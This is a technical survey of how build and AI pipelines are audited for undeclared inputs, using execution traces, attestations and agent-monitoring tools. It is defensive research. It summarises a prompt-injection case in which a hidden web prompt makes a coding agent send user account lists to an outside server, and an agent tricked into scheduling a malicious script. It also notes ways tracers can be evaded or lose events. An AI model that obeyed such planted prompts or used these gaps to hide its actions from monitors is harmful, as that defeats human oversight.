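# Detecting undeclared inputs, hidden parameters and side effects in AI pipelines

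## Declared inputs, actual inputs and the records that connect them

An AI pipeline is a chain of steps, called stages, that turns data and code into a model, a score or an action. One stage may clean raw data, the next may train a model on it, and another may measure the model's performance. Teams usually write a declaration for each stage, listing what it reads, which settings it uses and what it writes. Software uses declarations to decide which stages to run again after a change, colleagues use them to repeat the work, and auditors use them to judge what a reported score is based on. But a program can depart from its declaration, and build engineers, security researchers and machine-learning teams have developed several ways to find where a run has done so.

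In DVC (Data Version Control), an open-source tool for managing machine-learning pipelines, users declare the inputs and outputs of each stage. DVC's *Defining Pipelines* describes a stage as a shell command with a list of the files it depends on, the parameters it takes from a settings file, and the files it produces. For each listed file, DVC computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes when the file's contents change, and stores it in a lock file. On the next run, it skips any stage whose command, parameters and digests are unchanged. DVC's developers recommend that code ideally read and write only what the stage lists, but DVC runs the command even if it doesn't.

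An undeclared input is anything a run used that its declaration does not list. In the simplest example on DVC's reference page, a stage named transpose runs the script trans.r on rows.txt to produce columns.txt but lists only rows.txt as a dependency, so trans.r is an undeclared input. If someone fixes a bug in trans.r and then asks DVC to update the pipeline, DVC will keep the old columns.txt because neither the command nor the listed file has changed.

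A hidden parameter is a setting that affects the result but does not appear in the declaration. It may be a default value inside a library, a choice by the company that hosts a model, or an environment variable, which is a named value passed to a program when it starts. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point to retry policies in the software that collects training data. Changing how persistently the collector retries may change the contents of the training set, even if nobody touches the data sources or the training code. A hidden parameter is strictly a kind of undeclared input, but the separate name is useful because a setting often leaves no file to find.

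A side effect is a change that a run makes outside its stated output. Bazel is a tool that compiles and tests large software projects. Its developers warn against builds that write into their own source tree, because building one program changes the tree and may make the next program's build fail.

### Traces and attestations

To compare a declaration with a run, an auditor needs a record of the run. An execution trace records the events a program causes as it runs. Many traces record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. An attestation is a signed statement about how an artifact was made or a computation was run. In the model described in *Software attestations*, from the security specification SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the signature establishes only who made the statement,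 so a correctly signed statement can still be false.

A build attestation can be incomplete and still satisfy the SLSA specification. The SLSA format has fields for nearly everything a declaration ought to cover, but not all of them must be complete. External parameters, which a user of the build platform can set, must be complete at Build Level 3. Internal parameters, which the platform sets for itself, are optional; an earlier version of the format called this field "environment". A platform can therefore leave its own environment variables unrecorded and still comply. The list of resolved dependencies, meaning the files and packages the build needed, can carry a digest for each entry, but its completeness is "best effort" even at Level 3. Some producers may be tempted to fill this list by copying the declaration into it. *6.7.6 Build Provenance and Attestations*, part of the Bazel guide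 by the software company VirtusLab, tells them not to, since a record copied from the declaration will always agree with it.

A trace can supply what the build attestation lacks, and SLSA (2023) gives an example of a bundle that contains both. *Predicate type*, by Patel, Nadgowda and Yelgundhalli, specifies a trace format that identifies the monitoring tool and its policy and has lists for processes, network activity and file accesses. Only one of the three lists has to be present. The specification's example contains process events but no file accesses, so it would not show which files the build had read.

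### Four sets of inputs

For one run of one stage, it helps to keep four sets apart. Settings count as inputs here, alongside data and code.

- D, the declared inputs: everything the declaration lists.
- A, the accessed inputs: everything the run in fact read.
- T, the traced inputs: everything the trace shows the run reading.
- D\*, the influential inputs: everything able to change the result.

*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) defines the last set, D\*, as the smallest set of inputs (artifacts, configuration, code, environment) whose values can change the decision of a check. An input belongs to D\* if changing it alone changes the result in at least one situation.

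If the trace is accurate, T is a subset of A. Neither A nor D\* has to contain the other. A program may open a file and not use it. An input can also be influential even though this particular run never read it, such as a configuration file that the program consults only when a certain flag is on, or a module that does not exist yet but that Python would load in place of the current one if somebody created it.

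A declaration is sound if it covers every influential input (D\* ⊆ D). Declaring the entire disk would be sound for files but useless, since any change on the disk would force everything to run again. Similarly, for a correct build, Bazel requires the graph of declared dependencies to contain the graph of actual ones, with as little excess as possible. "Actual" in Bazel's rule means needed for a correct result, which is closer to D\* than to A.

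The Bazel documentation also shows how an incomplete declaration can go unnoticed. Package `a` uses package `b`, which uses package `c`. A programmer adds code to `a` that calls `c` directly but forgets to declare the dependency. The code still works because `b` brings in `c`. Months later, someone changes `b` so that it no longer needs `c`, and `a` breaks even though the change to `b` was correct.

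Soundness matters most when a team reuses an old result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla explain why. Suppose a check passed last week, and its stored record holds a digest of every declared input. If the digests still match today, the declared inputs have not changed. If the declaration is sound, no influential input has changed either. If the check is also deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same decision, then running it again would give last week's answer, so the team can skip it. Without soundness, an influential input outside D may have changed while the record still appears valid, and no release procedure that checks only declared inputs can detect the change.

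The argument also depends on the digests covering the contents of every input file. Bazel's developers discourage declaring a whole directory as a single input, because Bazel then detects added or deleted files but not edits to existing ones.

Nobody has a complete list of D\* for any sizeable program, so auditors usually settle for a check they can compute. The input closure, cl(D), consists of the declared inputs and everything they pull in. An input-closure check tests whether everything the program read is in cl(D), which in practice means testing whether T ⊆ cl(D). Tools differ in what they count as pulled in. Bazel follows declared links between build targets, so programmers need not list indirect dependencies. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla start at a stage's script and follow Python import statements from module to module. DVC follows no imports when it decides whether to skip a stage. The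 same declaration can therefore pass under one convention and fail under another, and a report of the check is hard to interpret unless it states the convention.

### An evaluation stage, worked through

Take an imaginary stage that tests a text classifier. Its declaration lists three inputs, evaluate.py, model.pkl and test.csv, and one output, scores.json. An auditor traces its file activity. The trace shows the three declared files, and it also shows the run reading metrics.py, thresholds.yaml and a cached tokenizer (a file that governs how text is split into units for a model), and writing a cache file in the user's home directory. (A real trace would include the Python interpreter and hundreds of library files, which the example leaves out.)

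Some facts are not in the trace. The script evaluate.py imports metrics.py, which computes the score. The file thresholds.yaml sets the pass mark at 0.80. An old line of code still loads the cached tokenizer, but model.pkl contains its own tokenizer and the script never uses the cached one. The script reads its averaging method from the environment variable AVERAGING.

That variable determines whether the model passes. Suppose test.csv has 100 messages, 90 ordinary and 10 urgent, and the model labels all 90 ordinary ones correctly but only 2 of the urgent ones. With AVERAGING set to "micro", metrics.py pools the messages and reports 92/100 = 0.92. With "macro", it averages the accuracy for each class and reports (1.00 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60. The model passes with "micro" and fails with "macro", even though the input files are identical.

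In the table below, X − Y stands for the members of X that are absent from Y, and the closure follows Python imports.

| Difference | Members | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T − D | metrics.py, thresholds.yaml, cached tokenizer | Undeclared inputs that the trace reveals |
| T − cl(D) | thresholds.yaml, cached tokenizer | What an input-closure check reports |
| D − T | none | The run read every declared input |
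| A − T | AVERAGING | The run used it and the file trace has no entry for it |
| T − D\* | cached tokenizer | Read, but without influence |
| D\* − D | metrics.py, thresholds.yaml, AVERAGING | The declaration is unsound |
| D\* − cl(D) | thresholds.yaml, AVERAGING | Still missing once imports count as declared |
| Observed writes − declared writes | the cache file | A side effect |

An auditor who has only the declaration and the trace can compute T − D, D − T and, with some analysis of the code, T − cl(D). To compute the rows that contain D\*, the auditor must also know what the program does with its inputs. In this example, T − D has three entries, two of which matter, but it omits the variable that reverses the verdict.

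The tokenizer is the false alarm, because its contents make no difference to the score in any run that finishes. (A corrupt tokenizer would crash the stage.) The trace alone isn't enough to establish this. In a pipeline where the model relied on the cached copy, the same trace entry might be the most important one. An edit to a file that does affect the score can also be harmless, such as adding a helper function to metrics.py that nothing calls. In 22 of the 40 cases that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla audited by hand, the undeclared dependency was real but the change to it was harmless.

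The trace misses AVERAGING because a program receives its environment variables when it starts and holds them in its own memory. Looking one up later is an ordinary memory read, which involves no file and usually no request to the operating system. A monitor that recorded the environment at start-up would have caught AVERAGING, but would have listed it among dozens of other variables with no sign that it mattered. In an SLSA attestation, AVERAGING would count as an external parameter if a user of the build platform had set it, and as an optional internal parameter if the platform had set it.

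An import closure finds metrics.py but misses thresholds.yaml, because the script opens the YAML file by name instead of importing it. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla extend their analysis to configuration files whose names appear as text in the code, which would catch this one. Such analysis still misses paths built at run time, dynamically imported modules, and data outside the repository.

The cache file, a side effect of this run, did no harm during it. But if the next run reads intermediate results from the file, it becomes an undeclared input to that run.

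### Hermetic execution and reproducible builds

All of this is detection after the fact. The alternative is hermetic execution, in which the run can reach only its declared inputs. SLSA's *Requirements*, an early draft, required the build to declare every step, source and dependency up front, using references that cannot later point to something else, and to run without network access. This applied only at the draft's highest level, Level 4, which SLSA version 1.0 deferred to a future version.

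Sandboxes put the idea into practice. VirtusLab's *2.3.2 Sandboxing* describes how Bazel copies or links the declared inputs into a separate directory, runs the tool there, and keeps only the declared outputs. The package manager Nix also cuts builds off from outside environment variables, network resources and file paths, according to *SLSA compliance*, the security company Fluid Attacks' account of its own builds.

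Running the evaluation stage in that stricter kind of sandbox makes most of its gaps hard to overlook. The import of metrics.py fails and the stage crashes, so a programmer adds the file to the declaration. Loading the tokenizer also fails, so someone deletes the leftover line. The cache file disappears with the temporary directory. With the environment cleared, evaluate.py uses the default averaging method in its code, which a reader can at least find in a declared file. The gap involving thresholds.yaml may still go unnoticed, because a program that cannot find its settings file may continue with a built-in pass mark instead of stopping. In that case, the sandbox changes the result without producing an error.

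Hermetic execution also does not eliminate every source of variation. VirtusLab's *2.3.3 Non-Determinism Sources* gives the example of a Bazel rule that writes the output of the date command to a file. The rule is valid and reads no undeclared file, but its output depends on the clock. Random numbers and differences between processors can also make output vary.

Reproducible builds address that weakness. A build is reproducible if running it again on identical inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output, so an outsider can repeat it and compare digests. If the digests differ, something that the declared inputs do not account for differed between the runs. A match is weaker evidence, because the comparison can expose only influences that varied between the runs. For example, if the evaluation stage is repeated on the same laptop with AVERAGING still set to "micro", scores.json will be identical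 and the comparison will not reveal the effect of that setting. For this reason, Bazel's developers advise running builds from a variety of machines, and inside a container (an isolated software environment) that holds only the source code and an explicit list of tools.

### Why lineage is harder to establish for AI

Lineage is the record of which artifacts came from which. Cesarano and Monperrus want AI systems to have traceability, which means that someone can list and verify everything any artifact derives from and everything that derives from it. They argue that AI systems lack this property and call the shortfall the traceability gap.

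Non-determinism is the main obstacle. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In training, the order depends on how the graphics processors schedule their work, and the small differences compound over millions of steps. As training is ordinarily done, two runs with the same data, code and hardware end with different weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If their digests differ, the cause could be rounding, an undeclared input or sabotage, and an investigator cannot tell which from the digests alone. An investigator who doubts a lineage record for ordinary software can rebuild the program and compare, but for a trained model the record made at the time may be the only account available.

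Models also have several parents. A distilled model, which learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, inherits from both the larger model and the dataset used for the imitation. A merged model averages the weights of several others and inherits from each. Ordinary programs also combine many libraries, and SLSA's build format can list more than one dependency, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the contrast with ordinary software when they describe its derivations as single-parent and say that existing attestation formats can represent only single-parent steps. They argue more convincingly that nobody can confirm a claimed parent by recomputing a non-deterministic step, and that inspecting a model's weights does not reveal how it will behave. Tracing a fault back therefore means following every parent's history using records alone.

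Model names add to the confusion because people commonly keep using the same name after a model has been quantized. Engineers often quantize a model before putting it into service, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. The quantized model is a different artifact and behaves somewhat differently from the original.

Other inputs come together only when someone uses the system. Many deployed models retrieve documents from a collection to help answer a question, so a single response may depend on the model, a prompt template, the state of the document index, the filters on the output and the sampling settings. A declaration written in advance can name the collection but not the documents the system will read, because those depend on the question. Even a complete list of inputs can omit a relation between two of them. An embedding model turns text into the numerical form that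 a document index searches, and the index works only with the embedding model that produced it. If an operator updates the embedding model but keeps the old index, the results get worse with no error message, even if both are on the list.

Cesarano and Monperrus also want lineage to include policy decisions, such as the score a model must reach before release, because changing a threshold can change which model is released even if every training input stays the same. In the evaluation stage above, that threshold is in thresholds.yaml, which the stage does not declare.

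Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion image-text pairs. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, and recommended that developers deprecate the models trained on it and stop distributing them where feasible. Nobody could produce a full list of those models, because no software tracked the lineage from the dataset to what others had built from it.

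## How execution tracing works and what it misses

A trace can miss much of what a run did. The gap between the traced inputs (T) and the accessed inputs (A) depends partly on where the monitor sits between the program and the disk.

When evaluate.py, the script in the evaluation stage above, reads thresholds.yaml, Python passes the file name to a function in the C library, a set of standard routines that most programs on the machine share. The C library makes the openat system call, which hands control to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel copies the file name out of the program's memory, finds the file, checks that the program may read it, and returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. Python then uses the descriptor in further system calls to read the contents and close the file. A monitor can record this read in the C library, at the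 system call, or deeper inside the kernel.

### Preloading, ptrace and eBPF

Library preloading records file calls from Python to the C library. The system loads a substitute library ahead of the real one, and the substitute records the file name and passes the call on. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2020) describes Rattle, a build tool that uses preloading to trace each command's inputs, so programmers don't have to declare them.

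Preloading misses any program that does not go through the shared library. A statically linked program contains its own copy of the routines, and programs written in Go typically make system calls directly. If evaluate.py started a download tool written in Go, the trace would probably miss the tool's file accesses. macOS blocks preloading for its own programs, including the standard C compiler. The recording code also runs inside the program's own memory, so a hostile program can tamper with it. Spall and colleagues had little trouble with these limits, but they were tracing ordinary builds, which are not written to hide anything.

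Ptrace, a system call that lets one process control another, allows the monitor to run outside the program. The standard Linux tracing command, strace, uses it. The kernel halts the program when it calls openat and again when the call returns, and each time the tracer can inspect the arguments or the result before letting the program continue. This works regardless of how the program was compiled.

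Tracing with ptrace is slow because it repeatedly stops and restarts the traced process. *A model and framework for reliable build systems* (Coetzee, Bhaskar and Necula, 2012) reports "crippling overhead" from sending every system call in a build through one ptrace monitor. Tracing is also vulnerable to interference, because a process can have only one tracer at a time and a malicious program can use this limit to shut others out (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026, *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*). Still, ptrace may be the only choice in a hosted container whose user has no access to the underlying machine.

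eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) lets an administrator load small programs into a running Linux kernel. Before accepting one, the kernel checks that it will finish and will not touch memory it shouldn't. An eBPF program attached to openat runs whenever any process makes that call. It puts a record into a buffer, the call carries on, and a separate process collects the record later. By default only privileged users can load these programs, which makes them harder to interfere with than a tracer outside the kernel. That protection is worth less if the traced stage itself runs with administrator rights.

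Houssel and colleagues measured the overhead of tracing on a 24-core machine. Their three workloads made 50,000 network connections, wrote 50,000 files and started 50,000 processes. Recording the start of the relevant system calls added between 0.8% and 1.7% to processor time for connections and processes, and between 8.1% and 9.1% for files. A record made at the start doesn't show whether the call succeeded. Recording the result requires a second hook where the call returns, which roughly doubles the work for each event.

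A hook at the start of a system call can also record the wrong file name, as can ptrace. The name is still in the program's memory when the monitor copies it, and the program can change it before the kernel makes its own copy. The trace then shows a harmless file while the kernel opens a different one. Houssel and colleagues count 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 as taking at least one argument stored in the program's memory, and in 96 of those 282, such an argument identifies a file.

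eBPF programs can avoid this by attaching to the Linux Security Module (LSM) interface, where the kernel decides whether to allow an operation. By then the kernel has its own copy of the name. If the monitor is last in the line of security checks, it runs only for operations that all the others have allowed, so one hook is enough. In the file workload this cost 7.3%. The LSM interface covers access decisions and not every system call, however, and it remains an open question whether its hooks capture every flow of information. Some kernel interfaces also bypass monitors that watch only ordinary system calls.

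### The in-toto runtime-trace format

An auditor who was not present at the run needs a signed trace. in-toto, an open-source project, publishes a framework for attestations and formats for particular kinds of attestation, including the trace format by Patel and colleagues introduced above. The trace format is now at version 0.1.0 and has four parts.

- `monitor` identifies the tool that made the trace. It can also point to the tool's configuration and include its trace policy, which lists what the tool was set to record. Both additions are optional, and a note in the draft asks whether the policy ought to be.
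- `monitoredProcess` identifies the machine, the type of job and the specific job. All three are required.
- `monitorLog` holds the events, in lists named `process`, `network` and `fileAccess`.
- `metadata` can hold the times at which the build started and finished.

The layout of the process and network lists depends on the monitoring tool, so software that checks them must be able to read each tool's output. File entries are more uniform, and each should give a path and at least one digest. A file can appear several times with different digests because a build may change it. The format has no dedicated field for whether the run read or wrote a file, which an auditor needs to know when looking for undeclared inputs.

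Missing or empty lists in a trace are also hard to interpret. The format treats a missing list the same as an empty one, so an empty `network` list may mean that the build made no network connections or that the tool wasn't monitoring them. The sample trace that SLSA published has an empty `network` list, and a reader can tell that the tool was monitoring connections only because the trace policy names them. Patel and colleagues suggest using a trace to prove that a build ran without network access, but this works only if the policy covers network events and the monitor lost none of them.

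Tools fill in different parts of the format. cicd-sensor's *Attestation predicate* describes a monitor for automated build jobs. The monitor lists the network addresses a job contacted and adds its own fields for domain names and rule violations. It omits `fileAccess` because it does not yet collect file evidence in enough detail, and "an always-empty field would be misleading". An auditor could use its output to look for unexpected downloads, but not to run an input-closure check. Its developers say the industry has not settled on a standard for this kind of evidence.

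Patel and colleagues warn that an asynchronous monitor, such as one that uses eBPF, may compute a file's digest after the contents have changed, because it cannot pause the build before the build uses the file. A synchronous monitor, such as one that uses ptrace, can pause the build when it tries to open a file, compute the digest and then let the build continue.

Suppose thresholds.yaml sets the pass mark at 0.80 when evaluate.py reads it, and another program changes the mark to 0.95 a few milliseconds later. A model that scores 0.92 passes. If the monitor computes the file's digest after the change, the attestation will identify the version with the 0.95 mark, under which the same model fails. The signature will still be valid, and the record may show no sign of the mismatch.

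Pausing narrows this gap without quite closing it, because ptrace halts only the processes it is tracing, and some other program could still edit the file between the digest and the read. Spall and colleagues describe a check that needs no pause. After computing the digest, the tool looks at when the file last changed. If that was before the command started, the digest describes what the command read. Otherwise the tool cannot rely on it. (The check does assume that nobody has set the file's timestamp back.)

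### From raw events to reads and writes

A monitor produces a stream of events, which someone has to turn into a list of files. The table's example is an imaginary data-cleaning stage that starts as process 10 in the directory /work.

| Raw event | Entry in the list |
|---|---|
| Process 10 opens rules.yaml for reading | Read: /work/rules.yaml |
| Process 10 tries to open local.yaml, which does not exist | Looked for and absent: /work/local.yaml |
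| Process 10 starts process 11 | None, but 11 inherits 10's directory and open files |
| Process 11 moves to the directory raw | None, but its relative paths now start at /work/raw |
| Process 11 opens jan.csv for reading | Read: /work/raw/jan.csv |
| Process 11 writes /work/clean.tmp | Write, under a temporary name |
| Process 11 renames /work/clean.tmp to /work/clean.csv | Write: /work/clean.csv |
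| Process 10 opens seen.db for reading and writing | Read and write: /work/seen.db |
| Process 10 requests more memory | None |

*repx*, a prototype that turns eBPF traces into build attestations, has rules for most of these cases. It follows every child process. Because the kernel reuses process IDs, repx tracks when each process began and ended. It also starts a new record when a process loads a different program.

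When a program opens a file by a relative path such as jan.csv, the trace event contains only that name, so the tracer needs the process's current directory to work out the full path. Linux lists this directory for each running process but removes the listing when the process exits, so a short-lived process may be gone before the tracer can read it. repx keeps its own record of each process's current directory, which child processes inherit. If repx misses a change of directory, it may resolve later relative paths incorrectly.

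Programs often write to a temporary file and rename it when they finish, so that a crash does not leave a partial output. If a program renames clean.tmp to clean.csv, a converter that ignored the rename would list clean.tmp as an undeclared output and miss the declared one, clean.csv. Temporary names also tend to contain random characters, which would make two identical runs appear to differ, so repx replaces the names it recognises with a fixed form.

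repx counts opening seen.db for both reading and writing as both a read and a write. Rattle computes digests after a command finishes, so if the command has overwritten a file it read, the stored digest describes the new contents and not what the command read. Spall and colleagues assume that what a command reads from such a file does not meaningfully affect what it writes back. That is reasonable for a compiler that checks whether its output has changed before replacing it, but wrong for a training stage that loads a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), continues training and saves the result under the same name. An auditor of that stage needs a digest of the checkpoint from before the run.

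Researchers disagree about whether to keep records of failed attempts, such as the one to open local.yaml. Houssel and colleagues want them left out of a provenance graph, which they say should contain only what happened. An auditor of undeclared inputs has good reason to keep them, because creating the missing file later could change the output. Coetzee and colleagues give the example of a header file added to a directory that the C compiler searches early. In the cleaning stage, a new local.yaml might contain settings that override rules.yaml, which could change every row of the output.

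The last step is to remove noise. The monitoring tool *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) drops frequent system calls that do not name a file, a host or a program. Most of them use a file descriptor, and the log already has the file's name from the call that opened it. The rest concern only the process itself, such as requests for memory or the time. Dropping these calls loses little when the purpose is to list files and hosts. But the time can be an input, as with the Bazel rule above that writes the date into its output, and this filter would remove the record of the call that read it.

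Filtering events early reduces the overhead of tracing. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and traced only one. In the process workload, attaching the monitor to that container alone added 0.45% to processor time. Running it for every event and discarding the irrelevant ones inside the kernel added 0.85%, and recording everything for later filtering added 1.66%. The option with the lowest overhead also leaves the least room for error in choosing what to trace, because an auditor cannot recover events that the monitor never recorded.

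### Why a trace can be incomplete

A monitor can lose events when they arrive faster than it can handle them. *WOOTdroid* (2026), which presents a tracer for Android, explains that monitors built on ftrace, a tracing facility in the Linux kernel, store events in buffers of limited size. When the process collecting them falls behind, new events overwrite old ones without warning.

Tracing systems can lose most of the events they are meant to record when under heavy load. Houssel and colleagues tested five open-source systems on workloads with a known number of events, such as 50,000 process starts. The four that build a graph of processes and files as they run lost between 90% and 100% of the expected events in most workloads. The fifth, eAudit, writes out a plain stream of system calls. It lost no events and added 12% to processor time in the file workload. These were stress tests, and a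 stage that opens a dozen files is unlikely to overwhelm any of the five systems. But a training stage that loads an image dataset one file at a time could produce similar bursts of events.

A trace with missing events looks just like the trace of a run that did less, so an auditor could mistake one for the other. By default, repx therefore does not produce an attestation if it has lost any events. An auditor can also check for lost events as in the stress test, by having the stage perform a known number of harmless operations and counting how many appear in the trace.

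Even when a tracer receives every event, it can't tell exactly which data a program used, because system calls often return more than the program needs. The call that programs commonly use to check whether a file exists also returns the times the file was last accessed and changed. A program may load a whole database file to use one row. Coetzee and colleagues note that a build tool must assume the program used everything it received, so it will repeat work unnecessarily. Rattle treats an existence check as a read of the file's contents, so a later edit triggers a new run even if the program never read them.

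Environment variables such as AVERAGING are an extreme case, since a new process receives all of them in one block, including those it doesn't use. Taint tracking could in principle follow each value through the program's memory, but Coetzee and colleagues warn that it is slow and may lose track of values when a program copies the variables into another data structure, as Python does at start-up. They propose replacing the standard routines with ones that return only what the caller needs, such as a yes or no for whether a file exists, so that each request would correspond to one real dependency. But someone would have to adapt every tool in the pipeline or write a wrapper for it.

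Tracing reveals less when a stage calls a remote service. If a stage sends text to a hosted language model for scoring, a kernel trace can show the connection, the address and the amount of data. It cannot show which version of the model answered or what settings the provider applied, because the model runs on the provider's computers. Monitors that capture unencrypted messages can recover the request and the reply, but they reveal the version and settings only if the provider includes them in the reply.

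A trace also covers only the path the program took in that run. Coetzee and colleagues mention a C++ project that uses one header file only in debug builds. A trace of a release build would not include the header, and a tool that therefore deleted the dependency would break the next debug build. Tracing more runs reveals more branches, but detecting influences that leave no event in a trace requires experiments that deliberately change them.

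### Linking system events to an agent's steps

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and use the network. The harness, the program that calls the model and carries out its requests, usually logs each step, but in much less detail than a kernel trace. In one AgentSpy test, an agent checking a bibliography ran a short piece of code, which the harness logged as a single action. The system calls showed that the code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles.

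The kernel trace, by contrast, shows the 35 connections but not why the agent made them. Three systems published in 2025 and 2026 try to combine the two kinds of record.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF to copy the agent's prompts and replies inside the encryption library, where they are still readable. Other hooks record the processes it starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. AgentSight then looks for three signs that a reply caused an event:

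- the process that made the system call descends from the agent;
- the event came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

If a model's reply asks for `python evaluate.py` and a child process of the agent starts that command 200 milliseconds later, AgentSight can link the two by process ancestry, timing and matching text. A second language model then reads the combined trace and looks for suspicious behaviour. In one test, a project's instructions led a coding agent to a web page whose hidden prompt made it send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence and merged 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. Zheng and colleagues present this and two other case studies but don't report how often the links are correct.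 An unrelated background task that the agent started earlier might match the timing and text by chance.

Delayed effects are harder to trace to the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) considers an agent tricked into scheduling a malicious script to run every hour. By the time the script runs, the agent may have exited. The system's scheduler starts the script, so its process does not descend from the agent's, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window.

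AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a numbered label and passes it to child processes, to files that labelled processes write, and to processes that later open those files. Labels also travel over network connections. In the test, AgentLoupe traced the scheduled script and its network connection back to the exchange that had created them. The same labels could link the cache file from the evaluation stage to any later run that reads it.

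But labels can spread too far. A process that opens a labelled file and ignores its contents still gets the label, and so does everything it writes afterwards. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, while keeping a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues call the resulting associations definitive, but they tested them in only two case studies and acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels are wrong or missing.

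Agent-Warden, from Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, addresses a narrower question: whether a process or file has any connection to the agent. It does not try to identify the prompt. Every process and file has a mark, m, which is 1 if there is a connection and 0 if there isn't. Only the agent starts at 1. When an event carries influence from u to v, the update is

m(v) ← m(v) OR m(u).

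Influence passes from a parent process to a new child process, and back to the parent when the child exits. It also passes from a process to a file it writes, and from a file to a process that reads it. A file marked as influenced keeps that mark when it is renamed.

In the test, a script started by the agent wrote a temporary file and another command renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script on the same machine then started the command `cat`, which read the file. The read set the mark on `cat` to 1. When `cat` exited, Agent-Warden also marked the monitoring script and the log it wrote. Agent-Warden marks the parent whether or not it used anything the child produced, so the link between them can be false. Cui and colleagues accept such false links to avoid losing track of commands that exist for only a moment. Marks on files disappear when the machine restarts, so a scheduled job that ran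 after a reboot would not be tracked.

Agent-Warden reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two software versions and two processor types. This shows that the rules work reliably on a scenario designed to exercise them. The runs don't measure the error rate for an agent doing varied work, where nobody has written down the correct graph in advance.

| System | What links an event to the agent | Test of the links | Added running time |
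|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Descent, timing and matching text | Three case studies | 0.4–4.9%; 1.7–4.5% when Bao and colleagues tested it |
| AgentLoupe | A label for each exchange with the model | Two case studies | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | One mark for any connection to the agent | One scripted scenario, correct in 120 of 120 runs | 0.2–3.5% |

The running times are imprecise because an agent may take a different route each time it does a task, and the model's response time varies too. Bühler and colleagues ran 12 tasks ten times with monitoring and ten times without, and the median run was faster with monitoring for 8 of the tasks. Monitoring cannot speed an agent up, so they attributed this to variation between runs and found no significant slowdown. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times per condition and Bao and colleagues five, too few to reliably measure a difference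 of a few percent. Agent-Warden was tested on 90 rounds of a scripted workload of process and file operations. The overhead on the slower of its two machines was 3.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, but the script did not include the long waits for a model's reply that take up much of a real agent's time.

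## Traces compared with declarations in software builds and AI-generated code

Software builds are well suited to comparing traces with declarations because the build tool already has a machine-readable list of what each step should read. Researchers have traced hundreds of open-source builds and compared the file accesses with these lists. They found undeclared reads in most projects built with one common tool, including popular and well-maintained ones.

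### Make and Gradle builds

In *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds*, Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues (2020) tested Make, the oldest build tool still in wide use, and Gradle, a newer one for Java and related languages. Both tools divide a build into tasks, such as compiling one file, and save time by skipping tasks whose declared inputs have not changed.

The checker BuildFS runs one full build under strace and has to match each file access to the task that made it. The process that made the access does not reliably identify the task, because Gradle runs many tasks inside one process. Suppose task A declares file 1, task B declares files 1 and 2, and the trace shows reads of file 1, file 2 and file 1 again. If A made the first read and B made the other two, the build is correct. If A read file 2, A has an undeclared input.

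BuildFS makes the build tool print a line when each task starts and ends, along with the task's declared inputs, outputs and dependencies. Printing makes a system call, so these lines appear in the trace among the file accesses. The declarations come from the running build tool rather than the text of the build script, so they include inputs that the script computes as it runs.

For each file that a task read, BuildFS then checks whether the declared inputs cover it. They do if at least one of these conditions holds:

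- the file is a declared input;
- the file is inside a declared directory;
- another task uses the file to produce a declared input.

The conditions can also be chained, so a file may count as covered through several intermediate tasks. A file that meets none of the conditions is a missing input. This is an input-closure check, T ⊆ cl(D), with its own definition of the closure.

The last condition can hide a fault. Suppose one task turns settings.txt into table.bin, and a second task declares table.bin but also reads settings.txt directly. BuildFS accepts this on the assumption that an edit to settings.txt will update table.bin and so trigger the second task. But Gradle compares file contents, so if the edit leaves table.bin the same, Gradle will skip the second task even though settings.txt has changed.

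A fault in the cqmetrics project illustrates the check. Make links three compiled files into a program called qmcalc. Each compiled file depends on a source file and on the headers it includes, which are files of shared definitions. The compiler can write out a list of the headers it used, and the project's build script turns that option on for all three files. But the script reads only two of the lists, omitting the one for qmcalc.o. If we call one of the missing headers metrics.h, the check runs as follows.

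1. The declared input of the task that makes qmcalc.o is qmcalc.c.
2. Between the task's start and end lines, the trace shows reads of qmcalc.c and metrics.h.
3. The file qmcalc.c is a declared input, so it passes.
4. The file metrics.h is not declared, is not in a declared directory, and plays no part in producing qmcalc.c. BuildFS reports a missing input.

If a programmer edits metrics.h, Make will keep the old qmcalc.o and may link it with newer versions of the other two files. A full build compiles everything, so it never reveals the problem. The developers had used a method that the Make manual recommends for tracking headers automatically. They confirmed the fault and fixed it.

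Sotiropoulos and colleagues selected 600 popular Gradle projects, 312 of which built without human help, and 300 Make projects from GitHub and the Debian Linux distribution. They looked for missing inputs, missing outputs and ordering faults. An output is missing when a task writes a file it does not declare. An ordering fault occurs when two tasks use the same file, at least one writes it, and the declarations don't determine which task runs first.

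| Tool | Projects with faults | Missing inputs | Missing outputs | Ordering faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradle | 73 of 312 | 122, in 58 projects | 35, in 20 projects | 80, in 25 projects |
| Make | 251 of 300 | 15,740 build rules, in 249 projects | Not applicable | 14, in 5 projects |

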